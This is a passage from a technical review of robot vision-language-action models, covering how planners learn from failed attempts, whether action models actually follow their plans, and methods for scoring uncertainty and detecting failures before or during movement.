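A system can also find out what the robot can do by letting it try. In LITEN, built by Shah and colleagues, the planner starts with no success estimates and has to guess a plan, which a fine-tuned π0.5 carries out. A vision-language model then compares images from before and after each step to judge whether the step succeeded and, if not, what happened instead, why, and what small change might help. These notes go into the planner's prompt for the next attempt. Neither the planner nor π0.5 needs retraining between attempts.

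Shah and colleagues tested LITEN on three tabletop tasks, such as stacking three objects, with up to five attempts in each of ten trials. Success rose steadily with more attempts, while a planner that wrote new plans without feedback almost never succeeded. Notes on only the successful steps helped much less. In the bowl-emptying task, performance fell sharply when the notes recorded only whether each step had succeeded, so the explanations in the notes seem to matter.

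The planner learned about physical limits this way, such as the sponge that was too wide for the gripper, and about tendencies of the action model. For example, when the planner instructed the robot to put a green cube on a purple plate, the robot put a can of beans there instead, because the action model tended to pick up larger objects. The next plan called for the can, which was just as good for building a stack. Measuring the arm's reach or grip would not have revealed this tendency.

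The method sometimes misidentifies the cause of a failure. After the robot failed to put a blue block on a green one, the notes could list the wording as the cause, and the planner would then ask for the block "directly on top of the center" of the other. The real problem was imprecise control, which the new wording did not improve. Such mistakes waste attempts and can make a step the robot is unable to carry out look like a language problem. Asking the model to explain each failure reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them.

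The planner also relied too much on early successes. If the robot stacked one can on another in its first attempt, the planner tended to repeat the step even after several failures. A simple count would help. After $s$ successes in $n$ tries, the estimated chance of success is $(s+1)/(n+2)$, which gives 0.67 after one success in one try and 0.33 after one success in four. The software could combine this estimate with the written notes and apply a threshold to it.

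A third kind of failure came from the order of the steps. In one trial, the robot put a cylinder on a sponge and then an egg on the same sponge, which knocked the cylinder off. Each step succeeded by itself. The notes described the collision correctly, but the planner did not make good use of them. A success estimate for each step would have missed this problem too, unless it accounted for the step's effect on what earlier steps had done.

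Learning from attempts only makes sense when a failure does little harm. A robot can learn this way with foam blocks, but it should not find out by trial whether it can lift a full glass bowl.

A planner can correctly diagnose a mistake but have no suitable command to fix it. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes a robot that picked up a mushroom instead of a hammer. The planner recognised the mistake and told the robot to drop the mushroom, but could then only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot made the same mistake again. If the action model also accepts commands such as "move up and right", or a position in the image, the planner can try another way to correct the movement before it has to call a person.

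## Checking whether the robot follows the plan

A check on the plan protects the user only to the extent that the robot follows the plan. Suppose the robot asks which bowl the user wants, the user chooses the plastic one, and the planner writes "pick up the plastic bowl". The question achieves nothing if the action model then reaches for the metal bowl because most of its demonstrations used a metal one.

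Let $p$ be the probability that the plan names the right bowl, and $f$ the share of attempts in which the arm follows the plan. In the remaining attempts the arm repeats a familiar movement, which happens to reach the right bowl with probability $b$. The chance of getting the right bowl is then

$$f\,p + (1-f)\,b.$$

With invented values of $f = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$, a question that raises $p$ from 0.85 to 0.95 raises the chance of the right bowl only from 0.71 to 0.77. If $f$ is zero, questions don't change that chance, even if the planner is perfectly calibrated.

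### Why an action model can ignore its instructions

An action model receives camera images along with the text, and training rewards it only for reproducing the demonstrated movement. If the images alone predict that movement, the model can do well in training without using the text. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this posterior collapse. Its example is a chest of drawers, which in most datasets means that the task is to open a drawer.

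Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, give a limit on how much the text can contribute. For an instruction $\ell$, a movement $a$ and an image $v$, the information that the instruction and the movement share beyond what the image provides satisfies

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v),$$

where $H(\ell\mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If 95% of the demonstrations in a scene put the bowl in the microwave and 5% put it in the sink, this is 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. With one task per scene it is zero. *APT* (2026) uses the same quantity to show that an image-only model can fit the training data almost as well as a full one, and argues that training therefore drifts towards the simpler image-only solution.

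A planner computes its plan from the images and the instruction, so an action model that also receives both may gain little from the plan.

Lian and colleagues tested how well a model could perform from images alone by training one without instructions on LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark with four groups of tasks. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead removed the instruction at test time from models that were already trained, including π0.5. The table shows success rates from both experiments.

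| LIBERO tasks | Trained with instructions | Trained without | π0.5 | π0.5, instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 98.8% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 92.4% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 98.0% | 10.2% |

The Goal tasks all share one scene, so only the instructions distinguish them. In the other groups, a high score is little evidence that a model uses its instructions.

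Fang and colleagues also gave π0.5 new, feasible tasks in familiar scenes. It completed the new task in 13.2% of episodes and the old one in 60.9%. Some new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so lack of skill partly explains the low success rate, but not why the robot carried out the old task.

Glossop and colleagues used a real robot arm to compare a standard VLA model with one trained on extra, synthetic instructions that gave each scene several possible tasks. The two did about equally well when the scene allowed only one plausible task. When the researchers added distracting objects, the standard model often wavered between tasks, and the model trained on the extra instructions succeeded twice as often.

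### Measuring the influence of a plan

Xie and colleagues, whose slow planner left the robot arms idle, also measured how much its plans mattered. They had adapted π0.5 so that its vision-language part writes up to seven waypoints. Each waypoint specifies a target position for the arm, whether the gripper is open or closed, and a duration of up to 32 control steps. A smaller flow-matching network then generates the movement to each waypoint in turn. This network also receives the images and the instruction.

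Their first measure, sensitivity, compares the effect of changing the waypoint with the effect of drawing new random noise:

$$S(\delta)=\frac{\text{median}\,\lVert \pi(q+\delta;\epsilon)-\pi(q;\epsilon)\rVert}{\text{median}\,\lVert \pi(q;\epsilon')-\pi(q;\epsilon)\rVert}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the generated movement, $q$ is the target position, $\delta$ is the change to the target position, and $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are two draws of noise. Everything else stays fixed. A sensitivity of 100% means that changing the target alters the movement as much as new noise does.

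The second measure, utility, is the success rate with the intact plan minus the success rate after erasure. To erase a waypoint, the software replaces its target with the arm's current position.

In the original version, erasing the target changed the movement 0.6% as much as new noise did. The network responded more to its other inputs. On the same scale, a different camera image had an effect of 281%, a different instruction 158%, and four extra control steps 19%. The network used the plan's timing but almost none of its spatial content. On the LIBERO-Long tasks, the robot succeeded in 91.0% of episodes with or without the targets, so the targets' utility was zero.

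A utility of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scenes in LIBERO-Long mostly determine the task. A plan could matter more where the scene leaves the task ambiguous, such as in a kitchen with two bowls. The sensitivity result is stronger evidence, because erasing the target amounts to commanding the arm to stay put, yet the arm moved almost exactly as before.

### Why high sensitivity is not enough

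Xie and colleagues tried to fix this by giving the target more influence. They fed the displacement from the current position to the target into every layer of the movement network. Sensitivity rose to 348%, but success fell to 15%.

The cause lies in the training data, where the waypoints come from the demonstrations. The displacement to the next waypoint is therefore roughly the sum of the movements that the network has to learn. If the target is 12 cm away and the segment has 12 steps, moving 1 cm per step fits the demonstration fairly well without using the images. Xie and colleagues call this the displacement-integrator shortcut. It leaves the robot poor at using camera images to correct its movement, and every failure of this version was a timeout.

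Their working repair, normalized goal modulation, keeps the added route but limits it. The target reaches the deeper layers only during the early, coarse part of generating a movement, through a gate

$$g(t)=\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{t-0.2}{0.3},\,0,\,1\right),$$

where $t$ runs from 1 for pure noise down to 0 for the finished movement. The gate is fully open until $t$ falls to 0.5 and closes completely at 0.2, so the details have to come from the other inputs. During training, the software also adds noise to the target while leaving the correct movement unchanged, which makes the target only an approximate guide. In 15% of cases it replaces the target with a placeholder. Both changes apply to every route by which the target enters the network, since one clean copy would bring the shortcut back.

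| How the target enters the network | Sensitivity to target | Response to camera image, relative to first row | Success with plan | Success lost after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0.0 points |
| Every layer, no limits | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| Every layer, with limits | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

The failed version in the middle row has the highest sensitivity and utility. The plan did control the robot's movements, but the robot rarely finished the task. An engineer therefore has to read both measures together with the success rate under the intact plan and the response to images. The middle row also used the older, slower planner, but that planner reached 92.2% with ordinary input, so it does not explain the low success rate.

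Even the repaired version follows the plan loosely. It still succeeded in 88.8% of episodes with erased targets, although a robot that followed those targets exactly would have stood still. This looseness helps when the planner misplaces a target by a centimetre, but it also means that confidence in the target predicts only part of what the arm will do.

### Timing and the limits of the evidence

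The faster planner cut the delay per plan from 1,094 to 125 milliseconds. The time for a full request, including the movement network, fell from 1,266 to 293 milliseconds, which is shorter than the roughly half a second each segment lasts. The arms then moved for 66% of the running time. Average success over the four LIBERO groups fell from 96.70% to 95.85% with the faster planner and rose to 98.45% with the repair.

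The test might be able to run while the robot is moving, because one more pass through the movement network takes about 160 milliseconds. Software could generate each movement with and without its target and compare the two before the current segment ends. Xie and colleagues did not try this.

Their evidence comes from a single architecture built for the study, and they trained each version only once. They measured sensitivity and utility in simulation. On a real two-armed robot, the original system succeeded in 48 of 60 trials, the version with the faster planner in 46, and the repaired version in 51. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Other architectures may behave quite differently, since *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that the tendency to follow visual shortcuts varies substantially between vision-language models trained on the same robot data.

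### When the arm responds but goes to the wrong place

A robot arm can respond to a new instruction without following it. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. π0.5 reached the requested object in only 42 of 200 episodes and usually went to where that object had been during training. When they left the scene unchanged and requested a different object, the arm changed direction, but in most episodes it went to the new object's old training location. The model would therefore have passed a test that checked only whether new words change the movement.

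Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to two routes inside the network. In one, the parts that process the image use the object's name to locate it, while the other runs directly from the text to the movement. With moved objects, the robot made 29 successful reaches in 200 by a stricter count. Blocking the image route reduced that number to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. With the objects in their original places, the robot still reached the right one in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one while the robot ran raised task success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, without retraining.

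The form of the plan matters too. *HAMSTER* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that draws a path on the camera image for a separate network to follow. With one such network, RVT2, 72% of failures occurred because the arm did not follow the path, and the rest were execution errors such as a slipping grasp. With another, 3DDA, only 10% of failures were departures from the path. Li and colleagues suggest that RVT2 has more trouble because it re-projects the image to new viewpoints, which distorts the drawn path, while 3DDA processes the original image. Both systems succeeded in nearly 80% of pick-and-place attempts, so the success rate alone would not have revealed this difference. The two failure types account for all the failures counted, so the count apparently excludes cases in which the path itself was wrong.

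Written reasoning gives mixed results. The model DeepThinkVLA writes a few sentences about the scene before each action chunk. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) steered this text as the model wrote it, which raised the accuracy of its claims about what the gripper held from 69.3% to 90.2%. Task success barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. In a smaller test of 100 episodes, the robot did no worse when gibberish replaced the reasoning.

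Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that reasoning had a large effect in the same model. They gave it instructions with the wrong object names on the LIBERO-Goal tasks, then inserted the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction. This raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points but left it 38.0 points below normal. The two results are compatible because the correct instruction was still present in the first study, so the robot could manage without the reasoning, while in the second only the reasoning named the right object. A plan can therefore seem to have no influence until it conflicts with another input.

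Evidence from driving is harder to reconcile. Karnik and colleagues found that better reasoning in the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 reduced collisions in difficult scenes from 15.3% to 10.7%, whereas *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that written reasoning had no measurable influence on the planned path. Agreement between text and movement would not show that the reasoning guided the movement. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that a model can write an explanation consistent with its action while computing the action in another way.

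### Comparing movements with the plan

Software can also check each movement against the plan while the robot runs. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of π0 that writes its next step as text. On familiar tasks the text was always right, and most failures came from movements that did not carry it out. Their method chooses among simulated outcomes, much as UPS does, but compares them with the robot's text instead of the user's instruction. It improved success by 8% on familiar tasks, and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of learned skills.

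The method takes the plan as given, so it enforces a wrong plan as strictly as a right one, and the plan still needs its own check. It also relied on copies of the simulator to predict outcomes, whereas a real robot would have to use a less accurate world model.

### Testing before trusting the planner's confidence

An engineer should run an intervention test on the action model before relying on a confidence threshold for the planner. The test needs scenes where at least two steps are possible and the objects have been moved from their training positions. The engineer keeps the images and the noise fixed, changes only the step, and records which object the arm reaches. A second set of runs with the correct plan shows whether the robot can still do the job.

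The share of trials in which the arm reaches the newly named object gives a rough estimate of $f$. If the arm succeeds in 95 of 100 trials, a better plan will nearly always lead to a better movement, so it is worth asking the user a question. If it succeeds in only 60, a check is more urgent below the planner, on the proposed movement or its result. As with the UPS threshold, the engineer has to re-estimate $f$ after each update to the action model.

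## Uncertainty read from the proposed movements

The action model's proposed chunk of movements is the last thing the software can check before the arm moves. Methods for scoring it differ widely in how much computation they need, especially for flow-matching models, which give no probabilities. All of them have difficulty when predictions spread widely but are still safe, as can happen when a bowl's rim has two good places to grip.

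### Entropy and token probability

OpenVLA describes a movement with seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It uses 256 bins for each number. If bin $v$ has probability $p(v)$, the entropy

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

is 0 when one bin has all the probability and 8 bits when all 256 are equally likely.

| Probabilities for the gripper's height | Entropy | Highest probability |
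|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.57 bits | 0.90 |
| 0.20 on each of five neighbouring bins | 2.32 bits | 0.20 |
| 0.20 on each of five widely separated bins | 2.32 bits | 0.20 |

The last two rows have the same entropy, although neighbouring bins produce almost the same movement. Entropy ignores the distance between bins, so a high value can mean either a choice between two grasps or slight imprecision.

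The highest probability is an even simpler score. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) averages it over the seven numbers and uses the result as the robot's confidence that it will complete the task. This is a strong assumption, because the model learned to predict the next movement, not the outcome, and can give a probability of 0.95 to a movement towards the wrong bowl.

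They measured the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They grouped attempts by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the robot reports a confidence of 0.9 in 50 attempts and succeeds in 35, then reports 0.6 in another 50 and succeeds in 30. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the error is 0.1.

The tests covered four token-based models in simulation, mostly using the confidence before the first movement. The models were miscalibrated, and some of the seven numbers were systematically overconfident while others were underconfident. Zollo and Zemel suggest that this may be because nearly every demonstration opens or closes the gripper, while wrist rotations are rarer. One of their remedies, action-wise Platt scaling, therefore corrects each number separately:

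$$\tilde c=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\sigma(\alpha_d\,p_d+\beta_d),$$

where $p_d$ is the highest probability for number $d$, $\sigma$ squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1, and recorded successes and failures determine the constants. Their other remedy averages the confidence over several wordings of the instruction, while the robot acts only on the original. This consistently reduced calibration error across models and tasks.

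Platt scaling needs records of failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* that temporal-difference calibration, a 2026 method by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, also depends on labelled successes and failures.

A check also needs uncertainty scores that separate failures from successes, which good calibration does not guarantee. A robot that always reports 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time has no calibration error, but no threshold on its confidence can tell its failures from its successes. Most of the studies below therefore report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

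### Why an average hides brief trouble

A single attempt can contain hundreds of movements, and the software has to combine their scores. The usual method is to take the mean. In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026), Tang, Wang and colleagues found that this often works badly, because a failure may involve only a few seconds of high entropy. The largest single value is no better, since successful attempts also contain short, harmless spikes. Two invented attempts of 400 steps show both problems:

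| Attempt | Mean | Largest single step | Largest 70-step average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: 1.35 bits throughout, except for one step at 4 bits | 1.36 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| Failure: 1 bit throughout, except for 60 consecutive steps at 3 bits | 1.30 | 3.00 | 2.71 |

Only the last column ranks the failure as riskier. To compute it, the software averages the entropy over a sliding window and keeps the highest average:

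$$S=\max_t\;\frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=t}^{t+w-1} e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the average entropy of the seven numbers at step $k$ and $w$ is the window length.

Tang and colleagues tested this on OpenVLA, with 500 attempts in each of the four LIBERO groups, half for tuning and half for testing. Their full method adds a weight for each of the seven numbers and another for moments when a command reverses direction. The table shows AUROC.

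| LIBERO tasks | Mean | 70-step window | Full method | Full method, tuned only on Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Object | 0.542 | 0.765 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| Goal | 0.641 | 0.837 | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| Long (LIBERO-10) | 0.468 | 0.699 | 0.838 | 0.715 |

On the long tasks, the mean was slightly worse than chance, and the window alone recovered much of the lost signal. The best windows for these tasks lasted about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, roughly as long as one grasp or placement. For a new kind of task, the last column is a better guide than the full method's results, because an engineer would have no failures from that task to tune on.

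Some of the gain could come from attempt length. A failed attempt usually runs until the time limit, so its maximum is taken over more windows. But length can't explain all of the gain, because the largest single step has the same advantage and did worse than the mean.

Tuning gave the gripper the maximum weight in all four task groups, which fits the idea that many failures happen at the moment of grasping or release. The evidence on reversals is less consistent. Tang and colleagues treat shaky commands as a warning sign, and the tuned weights support this on the Spatial and Long tasks. On the Object and Goal tasks, though, almost all the weight went to steady movement.

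### Learning when to ask for help

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network, instead of using a fixed formula, to decide from the token scores whether the robot needs help. Their action model was π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens. For each token, they computed four measures: the entropy, the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability, and two uncertainty estimates based on the action model's raw outputs. The small network takes the full sequence of these measures for one chunk and outputs the probability that the robot should ask for help before carrying out the chunk.

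The network needs examples of when help was necessary. Karli and colleagues compared two kinds of label. For the first, a person marks every chunk that does not contribute to the task, which is slow and partly subjective. For the second, the person records only whether the whole attempt succeeded. They also tested a plain entropy threshold, which they set by conformal prediction to miss at most 20% of the moments when help was needed.

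The main tests used a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, with 160 attempts in familiar scenes and 469 with new positions or objects. All figures below are measured against the chunk-by-chunk labels.

| Method | Familiar: needed moments caught | Familiar: requests justified | Changed: needed moments caught | Changed: requests justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on chunk labels | 78% | 80% | 43% | 73% |
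| Network trained on outcomes | 19% | 85% | 10% | 71% |
| Entropy threshold | 82% | 32% | 75% | 45% |

In familiar scenes the threshold met its target, but the reported averages imply that it would have interrupted the robot at about two-thirds of chunks, when only about a quarter needed help. As with KnowNo, the guarantee still holds when the score is weak, but the robot asks more questions.

The network trained on chunk labels did far better in familiar scenes but missed more than half of the necessary requests when the scenes changed. In failed attempts, it made its first request at the sixth chunk on average and about seven requests in all. The network trained on outcomes made its first request at about the eighth chunk and averaged 1.6 requests, but it almost never interrupted a successful attempt.

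Karli and colleagues attribute the improvement over a threshold to using the whole sequence of scores. That may be right, but their network also received four scores per token instead of one and learned from labelled examples. Training a network on the same labels with only the average scores would separate these causes.

### Spread among sampled movements

For a flow-matching model such as π0, the simplest score is the spread among action chunks generated from different noise. Extra samples take fairly little compute because only the small action part of the network must rerun. A common version, action-chunk entropy (ACE), sorts the sampled gripper positions into grid cells and computes the entropy over the cells.

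The two rims of the bowl make this score hard to interpret. Suppose half the samples go to a rim 8 cm left of the centre and half to a rim 8 cm right of it. The standard deviation is 8 cm, yet every sample is a good grip. For an unfamiliar bowl, the samples might instead cluster within 2 cm of a point where the fingers would miss. Judged by spread alone, the safe case appears at least four times as uncertain as the dangerous one. *LM-X* (2026) raises this objection, arguing that varied samples do not distinguish several valid behaviours from unpredictable control.

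*LM-X* has the network predict a variance with each velocity to estimate the size of its error. This avoids repeated sampling. But the predicted variance doesn't separate the model's lack of knowledge from other sources of error, and it doesn't guarantee safety on unfamiliar inputs.

#### A score from a single pass

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, estimate the spread without drawing extra samples. At each update, the velocity points from the current mixture of noise and movement towards the average of all the movements still possible. If only one movement is possible, the average stays fixed and the mixture travels in a straight line at constant speed. If several are possible, the average shifts as the noise clears, and the velocity changes.

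Their score, denoising acceleration, adds up these changes and divides by the average speed:

$$\text{accel}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\lVert v_i-v_{i-1}\rVert}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\lVert v_i\rVert},$$

where $v_i$ is the velocity at update $i$ and $T$ is the number of updates. In the earlier example, a coordinate moved from −1.0 to 0.4 in ten updates with a velocity of 1.4 each time, so the score is 0. If the velocity were 1.0 for the first five updates and 1.8 for the last five, the coordinate would also end at 0.4, but the score would be 0.8/1.4, or 0.57. The model computes all these velocities anyway, so the score costs practically nothing.

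Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the score's rank correlation with the spread of repeated samples ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. The objection to spread therefore applies to the score too, because a choice between two good grips bends the path just as an unfamiliar scene does.

Rao and colleagues then used the score to detect failures while the robot ran. To ignore short spikes, the software keeps a running total, with a minimum of zero, of how far the score exceeds its normal level plus a margin. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set on successful attempts. The table shows the share of failures detected at a target false-alarm rate of 10%. SAFE, included for comparison, is a trained classifier that uses the model's hidden features.

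| Method | π0.5 on LIBERO | π0.5 on RoboCasa kitchens | π0.5 on a real two-armed robot | Average of nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising acceleration | 85% | 49% | 94% | 69% |
| ACE | 85% | 30% | 79% | 58% |
| SAFE | 80% | 83% | 38% | 64% |

The free score did well, though SAFE was much better in the RoboCasa kitchens. SAFE had only 32 labelled attempts in simulation and six on the real robot, so the ranking might change with more recordings.

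In simulation, the alarms came a median of 18 to 34 chunks before the end of the failed attempt. But a failed attempt often continues long after the decisive mistake, so an alarm may still come after that mistake. In one example, a pitcher slipped out of the gripper, the score rose sharply, and the alarm followed several chunks later. Such an alarm can save time, but it comes too late to prevent damage from the drop.

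The score can also be computed for each arm separately. When an operator covered the left wrist camera, the left arm's score rose from 0.057 to an average of 0.095 and its alarm came after 1.2 seconds. The right arm's score hardly changed.

Some failures did not raise the score. In one, the robot misread the instruction and turned on the wrong burner instead of turning one off, and the score stayed low throughout. Drawing more samples would probably not have helped, because the error came from the part of the model that interprets the instruction. Small misses also went undetected in tasks that required precision, such as pressing a small microwave button.

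### Separating lack of knowledge from a free choice

One reply to the objection is to measure only epistemic uncertainty. This can be done by training several models on the same demonstrations from different random starting points. The models should all learn the same range of good movements where the data are plentiful, but they may differ where the data are thin. The epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions.

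| Two models predicting which rim to grip | Combined entropy | Average individual entropy | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give 50% to each rim | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One is certain of the left rim, the other of the right | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The difference between the two entropies can distinguish a free choice from a gap in the training data, whereas the combined entropy is the same in both rows.

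Flow-matching models make these entropies expensive to compute. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, proved that a closely related quantity, the divergence between two such models, depends only on the difference between their velocities. Their score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), runs one model from noise to movement and at each update asks what velocity the other would have produced at the same point:

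$$\text{VFD}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\frac{\tau_i}{1-\tau_i}\,\bigl\lVert v^{(1)}_i-v^{(2)}_i\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

The software averages this over several noise samples and over both orders of the models. With ten updates, the weight $\tau_i/(1-\tau_i)$ rises from 0 at the first update to 9 at the last, so disagreement about the nearly finished movement counts most. Two models that have each learned both rims produce the same velocities and score zero, even if they would pick different rims on a given run.

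Römer and colleagues report that VFD detects failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. They also used VFD to choose which demonstrations to collect next, which raised average success on three real tasks from 39% to 47% with the same number of demonstrations. VFD requires at least one more complete action model, which engineers have to train, update and run alongside the first.

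#### Small changes to the weights

Lee and Har avoid training a second model by adding small random changes to the weights of the first. Their method, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), creates four altered copies, runs them and the original with the same noise, and measures the variance of the five predicted chunks. The robot carries out only the original's movement. If the training data firmly determine the movement, a small change to the weights should hardly alter the predicted movement.

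With π0.5, the changes go into the large vision-language part, so it has to run again for every copy. PFD therefore needs more computation per chunk than drawing the same number of samples, which repeats only the action part. Two models worked nearly as well as five, with an average AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.866.

Lee and Har scored 6,000 simulated attempts with every method, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The scenes came from 12 altered versions of the LIBERO groups, with changes to object positions, surroundings or appearance. PFD scored higher than the variance of ordinary samples in all 12, averaging 0.866 against 0.814, which supports isolating epistemic uncertainty. But ACE, which also relies on ordinary samples, averaged 0.843 and beat PFD in six of the 12, so the formula for summarising the spread seems to matter about as much as the source of the spread.

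PFD needs no training, but someone has to choose how strong the changes should be. The best strength was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on a real arm, where a strength of 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 0.40. Lee and Har chose the real-world value using ten recorded failures, so the method depends on some failure data.

#### Distance from the training data

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, estimate the lack of relevant data directly. A network converts each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it internally. Their software stores the embeddings of the training demonstrations and computes how well they cover a new one:

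$$u(z)=1-k^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k .$$

Here $k$ lists the similarities, from 0 to 1, between the new embedding $z$ and each stored one. $K$ holds the similarities among the stored embeddings, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With a single stored example and $\lambda=0.01$, the score is $1-k^2/1.01$. An identical observation scores 0.01, one with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.75, and an unrelated one scores 1.

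The method has two main versions for SmolVLA, a small VLA model. One uses embeddings from the vision-language part, and the other uses the last internal layer of the action part, just before the model finishes generating the movement. Neither version changes the movement or needs retraining. The table gives the computing time for scoring 500 starting scenes.

| Score | Extra preparation | Time for 500 scenes |
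|---|---|---|
| Distance score, vision-language part | one pass over the demonstrations | 0.8 minutes |
| Distance score, action part | one pass over the demonstrations | 8.9 minutes |
| VFD | training a second model | 38.8 minutes |

Training the second model for VFD took about four hours on one graphics card, plus 35 minutes each time the robot received new demonstrations.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

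Keller and colleagues compared nine scores on the same SmolVLA models and ten LIBERO tasks, using only the image taken before the robot moved. In the next table, the first column uses a rank correlation to show how well each score ranked the tasks by success rate. The second column shows how well four of the scores identified which starting scenes led to failure within the same task.

| Score | Ranking tasks | Failures within a task (AUROC) |
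|---|---|---|
| Distance score, vision-language part | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Distance score, action part | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| VFD | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian approximation from two models | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| ACE | 0.43 | near or below chance |
| Number of demonstrations per task | 0.82 | (same for the whole task) |

The last row counts the demonstrations the model had for each task. This count is not an uncertainty score, but it ranked the tasks at least as well as any of the learned scores. The epistemic scores apparently detect which tasks the training data cover. That is useful in a new kitchen, where nobody has a count, but it hardly helps predict whether a particular attempt will fail.

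Chance partly explains the weak results in the second column. At that stage of training, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting scene, which no score based on the first image could predict.

Keller and colleagues created larger differences within a task by changing the inputs, for example by rewording the instruction, dimming the lights or blacking out the wrist camera. The AUROC for failures then rose to 0.79 for the action-part score and 0.75 for VFD. Even so, some easily detected changes did little harm, while others caused complete failure. Slight image noise, for example, made the wrist-camera images look unfamiliar without lowering success.

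Separate scores for each input can suggest how to respond. If only the instruction is unfamiliar, the robot can ask the user to reword it, and if only the wrist image is unfamiliar, someone can check the camera. But the separate scores did not detect instructions for objects that were not in the scene, because the words and the scene were each familiar. Scores that combined the inputs detected these instructions almost every time.

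Calling for help is also worthwhile only if the helper does better. Keller and colleagues handed some attempts to a second, more broadly trained model. The second model succeeded half the time when the wrist camera was blacked out, while the original always failed. But its success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the original's when something blocked the view of the target object.

ACE did poorly here and much better in the failure tests by Lee and Har. The two studies use different models and tasks, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but timing may explain part of the difference. Before the robot moves, the spread of samples mostly reflects how many good movements there are. After an attempt goes wrong, the robot may be in a position that no demonstration covered, and the samples can scatter for that reason instead.

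### Choosing the best of several samples

Multiple samples can also improve the movement itself. Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, draw ten chunks from π0 and carry out the one that a small network predicts to be closest to what a human demonstrator would have done. The network learns from recorded demonstrations, where the true distance is known. It estimates a high value that the distance should exceed only 10% of the time, and conformal prediction corrects this estimate with held-out examples:

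$$U(x)=f(x)+q,$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's estimate for a candidate $x$ and $q$ is the correction. The true distance then stays below $U(x)$ for at least 90% of candidates drawn under the same conditions.

| Choice among samples on LIBERO-Object | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One sample (standard π0) | 56% |
| Random choice from ten | 57% |
| Average of all ten | 66% |
| Smallest predicted distance | 73% |

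With 300 attempts per method, the gain from 56% to 73% is too large to be chance. The conformal correction contributes nothing to this gain, because adding the same $q$ to all ten candidates' estimates does not change their order. The guarantee also applies to a randomly drawn candidate, while the robot carries out the one with the lowest estimate, which may be low because the network made an error. And the bound limits the distance from a demonstration, not the chance of failure.

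Measuring distance from a demonstration also raises the two-rim problem again. If the demonstrator gripped the left rim, a good grip on the right rim gets a poor score. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise valid but unusual movements. This may have mattered little on these tasks, since averaging the ten samples helped, and averaging would be unlikely to help if the samples often split between two distant grips.

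The predicted distance detected failures with an AUROC of 0.884 on 600 attempts at the Object tasks. A simple measure of instability in the commanded accelerations, which needs no training, also reached 0.884. In a separate test on the Spatial and Goal tasks, the predicted distance scored between 0.48 and 0.57, close to chance. The predicted distance was more useful for choosing among movements than for deciding whether to stop.

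### Judging where the movement leads

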